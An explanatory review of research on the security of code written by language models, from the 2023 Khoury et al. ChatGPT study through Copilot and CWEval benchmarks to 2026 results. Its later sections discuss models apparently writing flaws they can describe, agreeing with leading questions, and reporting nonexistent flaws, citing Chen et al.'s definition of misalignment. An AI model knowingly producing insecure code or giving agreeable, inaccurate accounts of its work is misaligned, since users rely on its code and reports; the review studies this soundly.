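# The security of ChatGPT-generated code: the Khoury et al. study of 2023 and the evidence since

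## How the 2023 experiment was run and what "5 of 21" counts

Many people began using large language models to write programs from plain-English descriptions after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Code that does everything the user asked for can still be vulnerable to attack. To see how often this happens, Khoury, Avila and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write 21 small programs for their study *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* They judged only 5 of the 21 secure as first written. After further questions, ChatGPT corrected 7 of the other 16.

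Raphaël Khoury, Jacob Brunelle and Baba Mamadou Camara worked at the Université du Québec en Outaouais, and Anderson Avila worked at the Institut National de Recherche Scientifique (INRS), also in Quebec. The four posted their paper as a preprint in April 2023 and published it the same year in the proceedings of SMC, an IEEE conference on systems and cybernetics. In April 2026 they posted a revised version with the same two counts.

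### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and SQL injection

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owner did not intend. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists and numbers the types of mistake that lead to such flaws.

One example is SQL injection, number 89 in the catalogue, which turns up several times in the experiment. SQL is a language many programs use to query databases. In a worked example from MITRE's *CWE-89*, users search a database for their own items by name. The program builds its query by pasting the user's text between two quotation marks, after a condition that limits the search to that user's items. A user named wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` instead of an item name. The quotation mark after "name" closes the text early, and the database treats the rest as part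 of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the whole condition is true for every row, and wiley gets everybody's items. On some databases, a slightly different string would delete the items.

The usual fix, which MITRE recommends, is a prepared statement. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it and supplies the user's text separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever characters it contains.

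### The procedure

Khoury and colleagues used ChatGPT with a GPT-3.5 model, the latest version when they started. Their 21 tasks called for 11 programs in C++, three each in C, Python and Java, and one in HTML. Most of the programs consisted of a single class, and the longest had 97 lines. The researchers picked each task because a careless solution would contain one particular type of weakness. For instance, a program that writes to a database is prone to SQL injection, and a C program that manages its own memory is prone to memory corruption. This type is the program's intended vulnerability, which the paper lists for each program with a CWE number.

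None of the opening prompts asked for secure code or for a particular safeguard, such as checks on user input, though some mentioned that the code would serve a security-sensitive purpose. The researchers wanted to imitate a novice who asks for a program without knowing the details that make it secure. The initial program is the code that ChatGPT returned in response to the opening prompt.

They then questioned ChatGPT about its code. When the vulnerability was evident, they wrote an input that triggers it, told ChatGPT that the code "behaves unexpectedly" on that input, and asked why. In other cases they asked directly whether the code was secure against a named weakness. ChatGPT could often explain the flaw at this point. Finally, if the initial program had the vulnerability its task was designed to test, they asked for a more secure version, which they call the corrected program.

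It is doubtful that the person asking the follow-up questions is still the novice of the opening prompt. Khoury and colleagues describe a beginner who knows nothing about security but tests the code. Yet one of their programs passes an email address to the command line, where an attacker can append commands, and they note that only a user who already knew of the risk would ask about such an input. The 5 of 21 therefore describes what a novice would get, while getting the corrections requires knowing which attack to ask about.

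The researchers scored each program by their own judgement. They report no automated scan of the code and no measure of agreement between raters.

### The results by type of weakness

Five of the 21 initial programs, or 24%, were secure against their intended vulnerability. With the 7 corrections the tally rises to 12 of 21, or 57%. Sorted into broad types, the marks in the paper's table of results come out like this:

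| Type of weakness | Programs | Secure at first | Corrected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and path traversal | 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Denial of service, harmful archives and objects | 4 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Careless use of temporary files | 1 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| Cryptography, random numbers, stored passwords | 8 | 3 | 3 of 5 (one mark is doubtful) |
| Memory and integer errors | 4 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| All | 21 | 5 | 7 of 16 |

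Some of the failures were elementary. A small file server in C++ did not check the names of requested files, so a visitor could fetch files outside the public folder (path traversal). The corrected version had two checks, but the researchers thought even a novice attacker could get round both. Another program used a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, to check whether a password contained the username. An attacker who controls the pattern can make the search time grow exponentially with its length. ChatGPT said the time grew at worst with the square of the length, and its eventual fix relied on a library that the researchers could not find.

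The security of ChatGPT's cryptographic code varied with the programming language. Khoury and colleagues asked it for a program that encrypts a string with AES, a standard cipher, in Python, Java and C++. The Python and Java libraries they specified default to a mode called ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of text identically and so reveals patterns in the text. They expected ChatGPT to keep the default, but it chose a safer mode in both languages. In C++, where it could choose any library, it used ECB. Its Java password generator used a random number generator suitable for cryptography, while the C++ and Python versions used ordinary ones, whose output an attacker may be able to predict. The researchers questioned ChatGPT repeatedly about such differences but found no explanation.

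Khoury et al. thought that ChatGPT particularly struggled with memory corruption and secure data handling. But there are too few programs of each type to rank the types, because in a group of four, one different answer changes the rate by 25 percentage points.

### Three programs in detail

The clearest success is a Python program that stores a user's input in an SQL database. The initial program inserted the input directly into the query, as in MITRE's example. The researchers showed ChatGPT a textbook injection string and asked about the program's behaviour. ChatGPT identified the flaw and rewrote the database update with prepared statements. Khoury and colleagues thought the new code seemed robust, but they would have liked further layers of defence, such as checks on the input.

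A pair of C++ functions for storing and checking passwords also counts as corrected. The initial version stored the passwords in a database as plain text, so anybody who obtained the database could read them. Good practice is to store only a hash, a scrambled value from which nobody can feasibly recover the password. A random string, the salt, is mixed in so that two users with the same password get different hashes. The researchers asked whether the code met the best security practices. ChatGPT said it did not and produced a version that salted and hashed the passwords with bcrypt, a standard password-hashing function. That fixed the intended vulnerability. The new code still appeared open to SQL injection, which had made the Python program a failure, but that flaw did not affect the score here.

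The third program, in C++, takes two strings and their sizes and joins the strings. The initial version did not check that the sizes were right, so a false size could make it write beyond the memory set aside for the result. An attacker can use such a write to corrupt other data or take control of the program. The corrected version added a check against the sum of the two sizes, but this failed because the program still did not verify the sizes and because the sum could overflow. A typical integer in C++ has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If an attacker gives both sizes as 1.5 billion, the sum usually wraps round to a negative number, and a test that the available space is larger than the sum will succeed. ChatGPT added that the program assumed the strings had a proper end marker, though the researchers had told it that the marker might be missing.

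### What the marks leave out

Khoury and colleagues state that a mark of "secure" means only that the program avoided the intended vulnerability. They point to a C function that reserves memory at the user's request. ChatGPT repaired its handling of requests for zero bytes, the issue under test, so the function counts as corrected even though it contained other obvious vulnerabilities. The Java password generator, one of the five initial successes, used a sound source of randomness but produced ten-digit passwords. There are ten billion of those, or about 33 bits of entropy (the usual measure of how hard a password is to guess). When the researchers later wrote a better prompt for the same job, they asked for at least 80 bits.

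A program could count as secure without working. According to the paper's table, 17 of the 21 initial programs compiled and ran without errors. One of the other four, a utility that strips backslashes from text, is among the five counted as secure. Its intended vulnerability was a slow algorithm that an attacker could stall with a long run of backslashes. The researchers judged that the running time grew only in proportion to the input, so they called the code "likely invulnerable". Only four of the 21 initial programs (19%) both ran and were secure against their intended vulnerability.

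The result for the HTML task depends on where the questioning stops. Its intended vulnerability was cross-site scripting, in which a page displays a visitor's text without cleaning it, so that a browser may run the text as code. ChatGPT at first said that it could not create a complete dynamic page and offered only fragments. The table therefore marks this program "U", and the 16 failures consist of 15 vulnerable programs and one that ChatGPT did not deliver. When the researchers asked for a safer version, they got a complete page without the protections that ChatGPT had just recommended. After further requests, they got a page that cleaned the visitor's text and that they considered suitably secure, but the table still lists the task as uncorrected. By contrast, the zip-file program counts as corrected, although the paper mentions only a list of improvements that would secure the code.

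The revised version is inconsistent in several places. One of its seven correction marks is beside the Java password generator, which was secure from the start, while the C++ and Python generators, which failed, have no mark. The mark may be misplaced because the text lists the three programs as C++, Java and Python, but the table lists them as C++, Python and Java. If the mark follows the text's order, it belongs to the Python program and the total of seven is correct. If the mark is a mistake, ChatGPT corrected 6 of the 16 insecure programs, and 11 of the 21 programs were secure in the end.

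The explanation of the correction column is also wrong. According to the text, a "Y" means the corrected program is still vulnerable, but the descriptions of the programs show that it means the correction worked. The SQL program, which was soundly repaired, has a Y, and the file server, whose two added checks are weak, has an N. The total fits either reading because the column contains seven Ys and seven Ns.

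Other errors do not affect the counts. The table swaps the task descriptions of programs 2 and 3, listing the database task for the C++ program and the email task for the Python one, while the text has them the other way round. The languages of programs 8 and 9, C and C++, are also swapped. The SQL program is labelled CWE-564, which is MITRE's number for a variant of SQL injection involving Hibernate, a Java library, but the program is in Python.

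None of this changes the 5 of 21, but the later count of 12 is less certain. It is 11 without the doubtful mark, and would be 13 with that mark and the HTML page. If the password store and the memory function are removed from the published 12 because they still have holes, 10 are left, which is less than half of the 21. The paper's conclusion that ChatGPT could be led to write secure code for most of the tasks therefore depends on the narrow scoring.

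### How much 21 programs can show

A sample of this size gives only a loose estimate of a rate. A common way to express the looseness is the 95% Wilson interval. With p for the observed share (5/21), n for the number of programs (21) and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which comes to 0.279 ± 0.172, or from about 11% to 45%.

Even that range overstates what the data can show, because the formula assumes independent random draws from some larger population of programs. Khoury and colleagues chose every task for its risk, so a request that offers an attacker very little, such as a program that converts temperatures, could not enter the sample. The 21 programs also cover only 17 separate tasks, because the password generator and the AES encryption each occur in three languages. Three of the five secure programs come from those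 two tasks. For some requests there may have been no secure answer that did what the user wanted. The researchers call the regular-expression task "inherently dangerous" and think that ChatGPT should have refused it or added a warning.

The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 readily wrote code with well-known flaws when the task invited them and the user did not ask for security. It does not estimate how much of the code people obtained from ChatGPT was vulnerable. Khoury later joined Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues in a similar criticism of such designs, warning in *WildCode Revisited* (2025) that scenarios chosen by researchers may not represent what programmers really ask of a language model.

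Chance could also have affected the result, because the paper reports only one initial program per task and a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. For their 2024 workshop paper, *Analysis of the Effect of the Difference between Japanese and English Input*, Yamagishi, Sasa and Fujii gave GPT-4 each prompt 25 times. One English prompt, which asked for two Python functions to encrypt and decrypt a string, produced 11 secure programs, 5 partly secure and 8 insecure. The researchers excluded one more that did not do the job. A single try of that prompt could have led to any of the three verdicts. When the prompt asked for C instead of Python, all 25 programs were insecure, so a single try would have been enough. Nobody can tell from the 2023 data which of the 21 tasks would have given such consistent results.

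Khoury and colleagues list three limits of their experiment. They tested a single version of ChatGPT, and a much improved one was already available when they wrote. The chatbot's answers depended on the conversation so far, and in several cases the researchers got a valid program only by continuing with leading questions. The choice of programming language for each task could also decide the result, for reasons they could not predict. Yamagishi and colleagues also found that the language mattered, getting 11 secure programs in Python and none in C from the same English request.

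Later papers have not always reported the result correctly. Yamagishi and colleagues write in their introduction that six of the 21 programs (29%) were insecure, but their review of earlier work gives the correct figure of 16 (76%). *Decalage* (2026) loosely describes the study as concerning C and C++ code and says follow-up prompts helped "only marginally". Those languages account for 14 of the 21 programs, and ChatGPT corrected 7 of the 16 insecure programs (44%) after follow-up prompts. Even Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who include Khoury, list the 2023 study as a static analysis (an inspection of source code without running it) of Python and Java programs, which make up only 6 of the 21.

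## Prompted tests of other models, from Copilot to the models of 2026

In June 2021 GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, built on an OpenAI model called Codex. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested Copilot on tasks likely to produce known weaknesses, as Khoury and colleagues later did with ChatGPT. Copilot completed 89 unfinished programs in up to 25 ways each, and about 40% of the 1,689 results were vulnerable.

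### The Copilot test of 2021

Pearce and colleagues started from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses of 2021. They left out seven, mostly because nobody could judge them from a single file of code, and wrote three scenarios for each of the other 18. Each scenario was a short program with a piece missing, and a careless completion would make the program vulnerable. They threw out duplicates and completions that would not compile, then checked the rest with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, or by hand where CodeQL could not detect the weakness. Like Khoury and colleagues two years later, they looked only for the intended vulnerability and did not check whether the code worked.

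Two smaller parts of the study varied the wording of one prompt and tried a language for designing hardware.

| Part | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weaknesses, in C | 25 | 513 | 258 (50.3%) |
| 18 weaknesses, in Python | 29 | 571 | 219 (38.4%) |
| One SQL task reworded, in Python | 17 | 407 | 152 (37.3%) |
| Six hardware weaknesses, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28.3%) |
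| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (40.6%) |

In the main part, 477 of 1,084 programs (44%) were vulnerable. Copilot also ranked its suggestions, and in 24 of the 54 scenarios the top one, which a novice is likely to accept, was vulnerable. The rate varied widely by scenario. In one C scenario, all 24 programs used newly requested memory without checking that the system had granted it. In a Python scenario about redirecting visitors to a single permitted site, none of the 18 programs was vulnerable.

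In another C scenario, the program generates three random floats, and a comment asks for their conversion to text. Copilot's top suggestion was marked vulnerable because it set aside 32 bytes for each text and filled them with `sprintf`, which writes as many characters as it needs without checking the space. The largest float has 39 digits before the decimal point. A minus sign, the point and six decimals bring the text to 47 characters, and C adds an end marker, so a safe buffer needs 48 bytes. In a 32-byte buffer, the last 16 bytes of the longest text would overwrite neighbouring memory.

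But the numbers in this program come from `rand()`, which returns an integer no larger than 2,147,483,647. Even the largest takes up only 18 bytes with its decimals and end marker, so it fits. The suggested code follows a bad habit that would be dangerous with other numbers, but nobody could cause an overflow in this program. Pearce and colleagues state that they did not consider whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses they counted.

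To test the effect of wording, Pearce and colleagues took one SQL task and changed one detail at a time. The original prompt gave 6 vulnerable programs out of 25. Naming a well-known Python developer as the file's author gave 4 of 25, while naming Pearce gave 11 of 24. Spelling mistakes gave 13 of 23. With so few programs per wording, some of these differences may be chance. Code elsewhere in the file had a much larger effect. When the file already contained a safe database function, none of 18 programs was vulnerable, and when it contained an unsafe one, 17 of 18 were.

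The hardware part used Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Its rate of 28% is the lowest of the three parts, but Copilot often failed to write valid Verilog, and one scenario produced no usable program. The researchers checked all 198 programs by hand because they had no suitable scanner.

### Did Copilot improve by 2023?

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the 29 Python scenarios on a newer Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25% according to their abstract, but from 35.35% to 25.06% according to their introduction.

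Their table of results supports the 27.25%, since it adds up to 112 vulnerable programs out of 411. The 25.06% comes from dividing 112 by 447, a total they give in the text that does not match the table. The starting figure of 36.54% contains a copying error. For one scenario on hard-coded passwords, they list the original result as 1 vulnerable program out of 22, but Pearce and colleagues reported 11 out of 21. Correcting this raises the original rate to 38.35%, so the fall is from 38% to 27%.

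It is unclear how much of this fall reflects safer code, because the marking changed for three of the twelve weaknesses. Pearce and colleagues had counted passwords stored with an outdated hash function as vulnerable, but Majdinasab and colleagues ignored the strength of the hash, and the count of vulnerable programs fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46. Majdinasab and colleagues also had to replace CodeQL queries that no longer worked for hard-coded credentials, such as a password written into the program itself, where the count fell from 23 of 65 to 0 of 47. They replaced the query for one path-traversal scenario, about unpacking an archive, and the count there fell from 7 of 7 to 0 of 6. Without the password and credential weaknesses and this scenario, the rate of vulnerable programs was 34.0% in the original study and 34.9% in the replication.

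Some of the improvement may still be real. In February 2023 GitHub had added a filter to Copilot that targeted hard-coded credentials, among other flaws. But the share of programs that read YAML data unsafely, which can let an attacker run code, rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57.

### From scanning code to attacking it

The replication shows how much a result can depend on the scanner and its rules. Mohammed Latif Siddiq and Joanna Santos, who built an early set of security tasks called SecurityEval, checked code from Copilot with CodeQL and by hand. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of their samples, and manual inspection found it in 73.84%, according to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* by Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026). A scanner misses insecure code that matches none of its rules, and it can also raise false alarms, as the 32-byte buffer suggests.

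A second problem with static analysis is that a program that does nothing passes. Pearce and colleagues would have accepted code that updated a database record when the task was to delete it, as long as the query was safe.

Researchers have therefore turned to attack tests, which run the program on an input made to trigger the vulnerability and check whether it misbehaves. CWEval, a set of 119 tasks in five languages, combines these with ordinary tests of whether the code works. The prompt gives the model a function's name, a description of what it should do and the libraries it may use, but does not mention security.

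Log injection, number 117 in MITRE's catalogue, is one of the 31 weaknesses covered. Many programs keep a log with one event per line. If a program copies a user's message into the log unchanged, the user can include a line break followed by text that looks like another entry, such as a record of an administrator logging in. The flaw shows only when a message contains a line break. Removing line breaks from messages before logging them fixes it.

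An attack test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include. "Secure" on CWEval means secure against the intended vulnerability, as it did in the 2023 experiment.

### The functionality-security gap

When researchers test both whether each program works and whether it withstands attack, they can count the programs that work but fail the attack tests. Alfonso Cannavale and colleagues introduced a measure of this, the functionality-security gap, in *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026). It is the share of generated programs that work minus the share that both work and pass the attack tests.

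Santos de Moura and colleagues, at Ruhr University Bochum, used it in October 2026 to follow seven families of models over three generations. They had 32 models attempt each of the 119 tasks 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94% of the programs worked, but only 66% both worked and passed the attack tests. The difference of 28 percentage points represents about 3,300 of its 11,900 programs, which were vulnerable but would have satisfied a user who only checked that they worked.

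The gap can stay about as large even when a model's working code becomes safer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, two generations before Gemini 3.1 Pro, had nearly the same gap, about 0.31. But only 0.69 of its programs worked, so about 44% of the working ones were vulnerable, compared with 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap hardly changed because the newer model also wrote much more working code.

These figures describe a single attempt, which is what most users get. The researchers also calculated what happens over several. If p of n programs for a task work, the chance that at least one of k programs picked at random works is

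1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1 this is simply p/n. The same formula gives the chance of a program that is also secure, with p as the number that pass both tests. If only 2 of 100 programs pass both, one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, but 50 attempts contain a success about 75% of the time. The gap over 50 attempts therefore shows how often a model fails to find a secure solution even when given many chances. It was smaller than the single-attempt gap in every family.

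OpenAI's models improved the most. Their single-attempt gap fell from 0.30 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. GPT-5 had already narrowed it to about 0.10 in August 2025. No model family closed its gap, but in every family the newest flagship produced a larger share of working and secure programs than the first.

This partly contradicts Cannavale and colleagues, who had tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same tasks. They found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only one of the three with downloadable weights. The Bochum group tested five other families with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and the gap narrowed significantly in all of them. Llama therefore appears to be unrepresentative of models with downloadable weights.

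Models improved on some weaknesses but not others. Nearly every working program for the log-injection tasks was vulnerable, in every family and generation. HTTP response splitting, a similar flaw in which line breaks reach the header of a web server's reply, was just as widespread, except that GPT-5 avoided it more than half the time. Cross-site scripting disappeared from the programs written by OpenAI's newest flagship model but remained as common as ever in those written by Qwen.

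Some weaknesses came back in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow from its code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any newest-generation model. In another task, code from older Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek models did a plain text search, while code from the companies' newest flagships treated the user's search term as a regular expression. That lets an attacker stall the program, as in the regular-expression task that ChatGPT failed in 2023. CWEval has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so such reversals may not extend beyond those tasks.

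The Bochum group also offers an explanation for the differences between programming languages, which had puzzled Khoury and colleagues. In a task that involves checking the signature on a login token, 73% of the working Go programs were vulnerable, compared with 4% of the working Python programs, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm before it reads a token. Python did worse than JavaScript with YAML data. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, which most programs used, and 80% were vulnerable. None of the JavaScript programs were vulnerable, because the JavaScript library is safe by default. The researchers conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or prompt offers. This fits the Copilot test, where one unsafe function in the file led to 17 more.

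### Larger tasks

Models do much worse on benchmarks that resemble whole projects than on CWEval, which tests single functions. In BaxBench, models write the server side of a web application. Its creators successfully attacked around half of the applications that worked, according to Kadam (2026) in *Beyond Passing Tests*. SusVibes places a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs on its own, in an open-source project that once had a real vulnerability. Kadam ran current models on several benchmarks in 2026 and found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. Across the thirteen models tested, security rose with general capability.

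Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older set of short snippets. Lagonsin (2026) reports the results in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) report the lowest scores, in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They removed the code surrounding 150 known vulnerabilities in real projects and had six agents write it again from a description that never mentioned security. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks: restoring a function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project.

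| Test | Models | Worked | Worked without the tested flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval (Santos de Moura and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| CyberSecEval and SusVibes (Lagonsin) | Four models | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark (Wu and colleagues) | Six agents | 74–91% | 16–25% |

Claude Fable 5 had the best result on the last of these, with 25.1% of its 450 attempts both working and secure. GPT-5.6 Sol came close with 24.7%, although 89.1% of its attempts worked. The gap between those two figures is 64 percentage points, compared with 13 for the same model on CWEval.

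Much of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes had changed many files and lines in large projects. They also included weaknesses that tidy code alone doesn't prevent. The six agents avoided memory errors in 34% of attempts, since careful programmers add the necessary checks anyway. They avoided exposing private information in only 0.7% of attempts, because doing so depends on a decision about who may see what. The description did not state that decision, so some of these failures arguably came from not guessing a missing requirement.

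Other failures are harder to defend that way. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a Java service that imports archives of YAML files. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote 207 lines that passed all 14 functional tests. But the code failed all four security tests because it used a loader that creates any type of object specified in the uploaded file, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed.

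The agents produced working and secure solutions at least as often when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in a function. Wu and colleagues suggest that when only a small part is missing, the surrounding code leads the agent to reproduce the original mistake. Several of these researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tasks and was also one of the six agents. It ranked in the middle, which gives no sign of an advantage.

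### Has security stalled?

In July 2026 Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, announced that progress had stopped. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% across four rounds of testing and more than 100 models. Constantin's *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (2026) puts the first round's average at 55%. The latest round, described in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 led with 68%, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%.

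The choice of weaknesses largely explains these scores. Veracode tests for only four. In its 2025 results, models avoided weak cryptography 85.6% of the time and SQL injection 80.4%, but cross-site scripting only 13.5% and log injection 12%, according to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. If the four count equally, a model that always avoids the first two and never avoids the others scores 50%. Nearly every model also fails on log injection in CWEval, but there it is only one of 31 weaknesses.

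Veracode's pass rate measures only security, whereas the CWEval score also rises when a model writes more working code, even if that code is no safer. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by about 28 percentage points. About half of that rise would have occurred even if the proportion of working programs with vulnerabilities had not changed.

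Veracode averages whichever models it tests in a given round, so its average can stay flat even as each company's flagship improves, if it adds enough weaker models. Santos de Moura and colleagues instead compare each model with its predecessors.

Veracode no longer reported a stall in its next update, in October 2026. Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. The blogger Jeroen Vonk could not make the figures add up. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) points out that the average over the four weaknesses is only 50.4%. That was roughly one point higher than in July, while the headline average rose by six points. Cross-site scripting improved from 15% to 18%, and the other three hardly moved. Veracode had also tested 18 models instead of 11, so newer and stronger models may account for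 much of the increase.

The company called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but a year earlier Veracode had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5. OpenAI's larger models thus went from 70% with GPT-5 to 68% with GPT-5.5 and then 73% with GPT-6-Sol. In the attack tests on CWEval, OpenAI's models similarly improved greatly up to GPT-5, but not from there to GPT-5.6 Sol. "Stalled" fairly describes OpenAI's models between August 2025 and July 2026, but not over the whole period since GPT-4o. Nor does it describe DeepSeek, whose gap on CWEval narrowed mainly with its newest model, in April 2026.

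## Asking a model for secure code or for a fix

Khoury and colleagues wrote that in most cases ChatGPT "seems aware of" the critical vulnerabilities in its code, and that it produced some of them "knowingly". If a model can avoid these mistakes, users may get safer code by asking for it. But in 2023, ChatGPT's answers about vulnerabilities depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions.

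### What ChatGPT admitted

One of the 21 programs receives a zip archive from a user and processes each file inside. Two well-known attacks target such programs. In a zip slip, a file in the archive has a name like `../../settings`, so a program that doesn't check file names writes it outside the intended folder. A zip bomb is a small archive that unpacks to an enormous size.

The researchers first asked, "Is this program secure?" ChatGPT said it was. It mentioned several security topics, such as files that are not zip archives, but neither of the two attacks. When the researchers asked about each attack by name, ChatGPT said the program was or could be vulnerable and suggested sensible improvements.

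The admission about zip slip is doubtful. When asked whether an attacker could use the program to modify local files, ChatGPT answered no, because the program did not save the extracted files to disk. ChatGPT had misinterpreted the request, since the researchers wanted the files saved. But a zip slip attack works by writing files, so the program as written was probably safe from it.

Other conversations in the study also show how much the type of question mattered:

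| What the researchers asked about | ChatGPT recognised the flaw | ChatGPT missed it or was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Security in general | Stored passwords | Zip archive, Java calendar entry |
| An input that triggers the flaw | File server, email on the command line, SQL database, product of integers | Regular expression |
| An attack or weakness by name | Zip archive, Java calendar entry, regular expression, temporary file | Backslash utility |

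The backslash utility is the most revealing case because the researchers judged it secure, one of only five programs that they did, yet ChatGPT said that it was vulnerable to the attack they asked about and needed more input checks. ChatGPT agreed that its program was vulnerable in all five conversations in the bottom row. A chatbot that said yes to every such question would have given the same answers, so agreeing with a leading question may not show knowledge. A good correction is better evidence, because replacing a concatenated SQL query with a prepared statement requires more than agreement.

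Newer models also report flaws that don't exist. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to find and fix flaws in code from developers' conversations with ChatGPT. One file held a single harmless line of C that prints a fixed message. GPT-4.1 reported at least two types of weakness in it, and the other two models reported four each. GPT-5's list included log injection, although the line contains no text that an attacker could supply.

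### Why a model might write a flaw it can describe

There are several possible explanations. A language model learns to produce likely code, which is often not the best code. If the request doesn't mention security, a short, unprotected program may seem to satisfy it. The model may also fail to account for attackers. Khoury and colleagues favoured this explanation because ChatGPT repeatedly told them that users could avoid problems by "not feeding an invalid input". Finally, the model may identify a weakness only after someone points it out.

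These explanations overlap but suggest different remedies. A general request for secure code should be enough if the problem is only that the prompt didn't mention security, but naming the particular weakness will help more if the model must be told what to look for.

OpenAI researchers had discussed the first explanation before ChatGPT existed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, the model behind Copilot. They predicted in an appendix that it would continue insecure code with more insecure code, whether or not it could write better. They counted a model as misaligned with its user's intent if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, and two conditions hold:

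- The model is capable of producing the preferred output. It counts as capable if, for example, a better prompt or a little extra training brings the ability out.
- The model is capable of telling situations in which the user wants the one output from situations in which the user wants the other.

They tested this with ordinary bugs on 158 programming problems. They placed three solved examples with subtle mistakes before some of the problems. Codex wrote worse code after these examples than after three correct ones, and the difference grew with model size. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

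Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned, but they acknowledged that unfamiliar input might instead have left the model unable to write good code at that point. They thought this unlikely to matter much because Codex had learned from GitHub, where such bugs are common. For the second condition, they assumed that a little training would teach the model to detect the instruction.

In the 2023 experiment, the password functions come closest to meeting this definition. Hardly anybody would want passwords stored as plain text, and ChatGPT switched to bcrypt although the researchers had not mentioned hashes, so it could write the better version. The researchers did not test whether it could tell from the original request that the user wanted protection. Chen and colleagues did not test the equivalent either, so this program probably qualifies by their standard. However, ChatGPT corrected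 only 7 of the 16 insecure programs, and for most of the others there is no evidence that it could have done better. The definition requires only ability, so meeting it does not show that ChatGPT wrote the flaw "knowingly".

*Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of knowledge. It describes programs in which a model had written a password into the code and added a comment warning against doing so. The model gave the warning with the code, not in reply to a leading question afterwards.

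### Asking for security at the start

Tony and colleagues gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 150 tasks that were likely to produce weaknesses, and checked the Python code mainly with the static analysis tool Bandit. Adding the word "secure" to the prompt cut the number of weaknesses per line by 28%, 37% and 43% respectively, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Naming the weakness to avoid worked better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but worse for GPT-3.5.

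Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues ran each of 202 Python prompts ten times per model in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (2025). They counted a program as vulnerable only if two scanners agreed that it had the expected weakness, which keeps the rates low. Opening the prompt with a sentence that cast the model as a security-aware developer reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 7.4% to 3.3% for GPT-4o, but raised it from 6.0% to 6.4% for GPT-3.5.

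A novice using ChatGPT in early 2023 might therefore have gained little by mentioning security. But the evidence on GPT-3.5 is mixed. Bruni and colleagues cite an experiment by Firouzi and Ghafari in which GPT-3.5 answered 100 questions about encryption. Three answers were free of security violations at first, but 42 were secure when the prompt asked for a secure solution.

These studies relied on scanners. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, instead used the attack tests of CWEval. They compared prompts containing the task alone, the task with a general request for secure code, and the task with guidance on its likely weaknesses. To produce that guidance, another language model first reads the task and lists the weaknesses likely to arise. The software then adds the official descriptions and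 remedies for them from MITRE's catalogue to the prompt.

Six models with downloadable weights each wrote ten programs for every task. The table gives the average share of tasks for which at least one of the ten programs passed, so the figures are higher than they would be for a single attempt.

| Prompt | Worked | Worked and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 81.1% | 49.7% |
| General request for secure code | 80.8% | 61.9% |
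| Likely weaknesses listed first | 78.9% | 69.6% |

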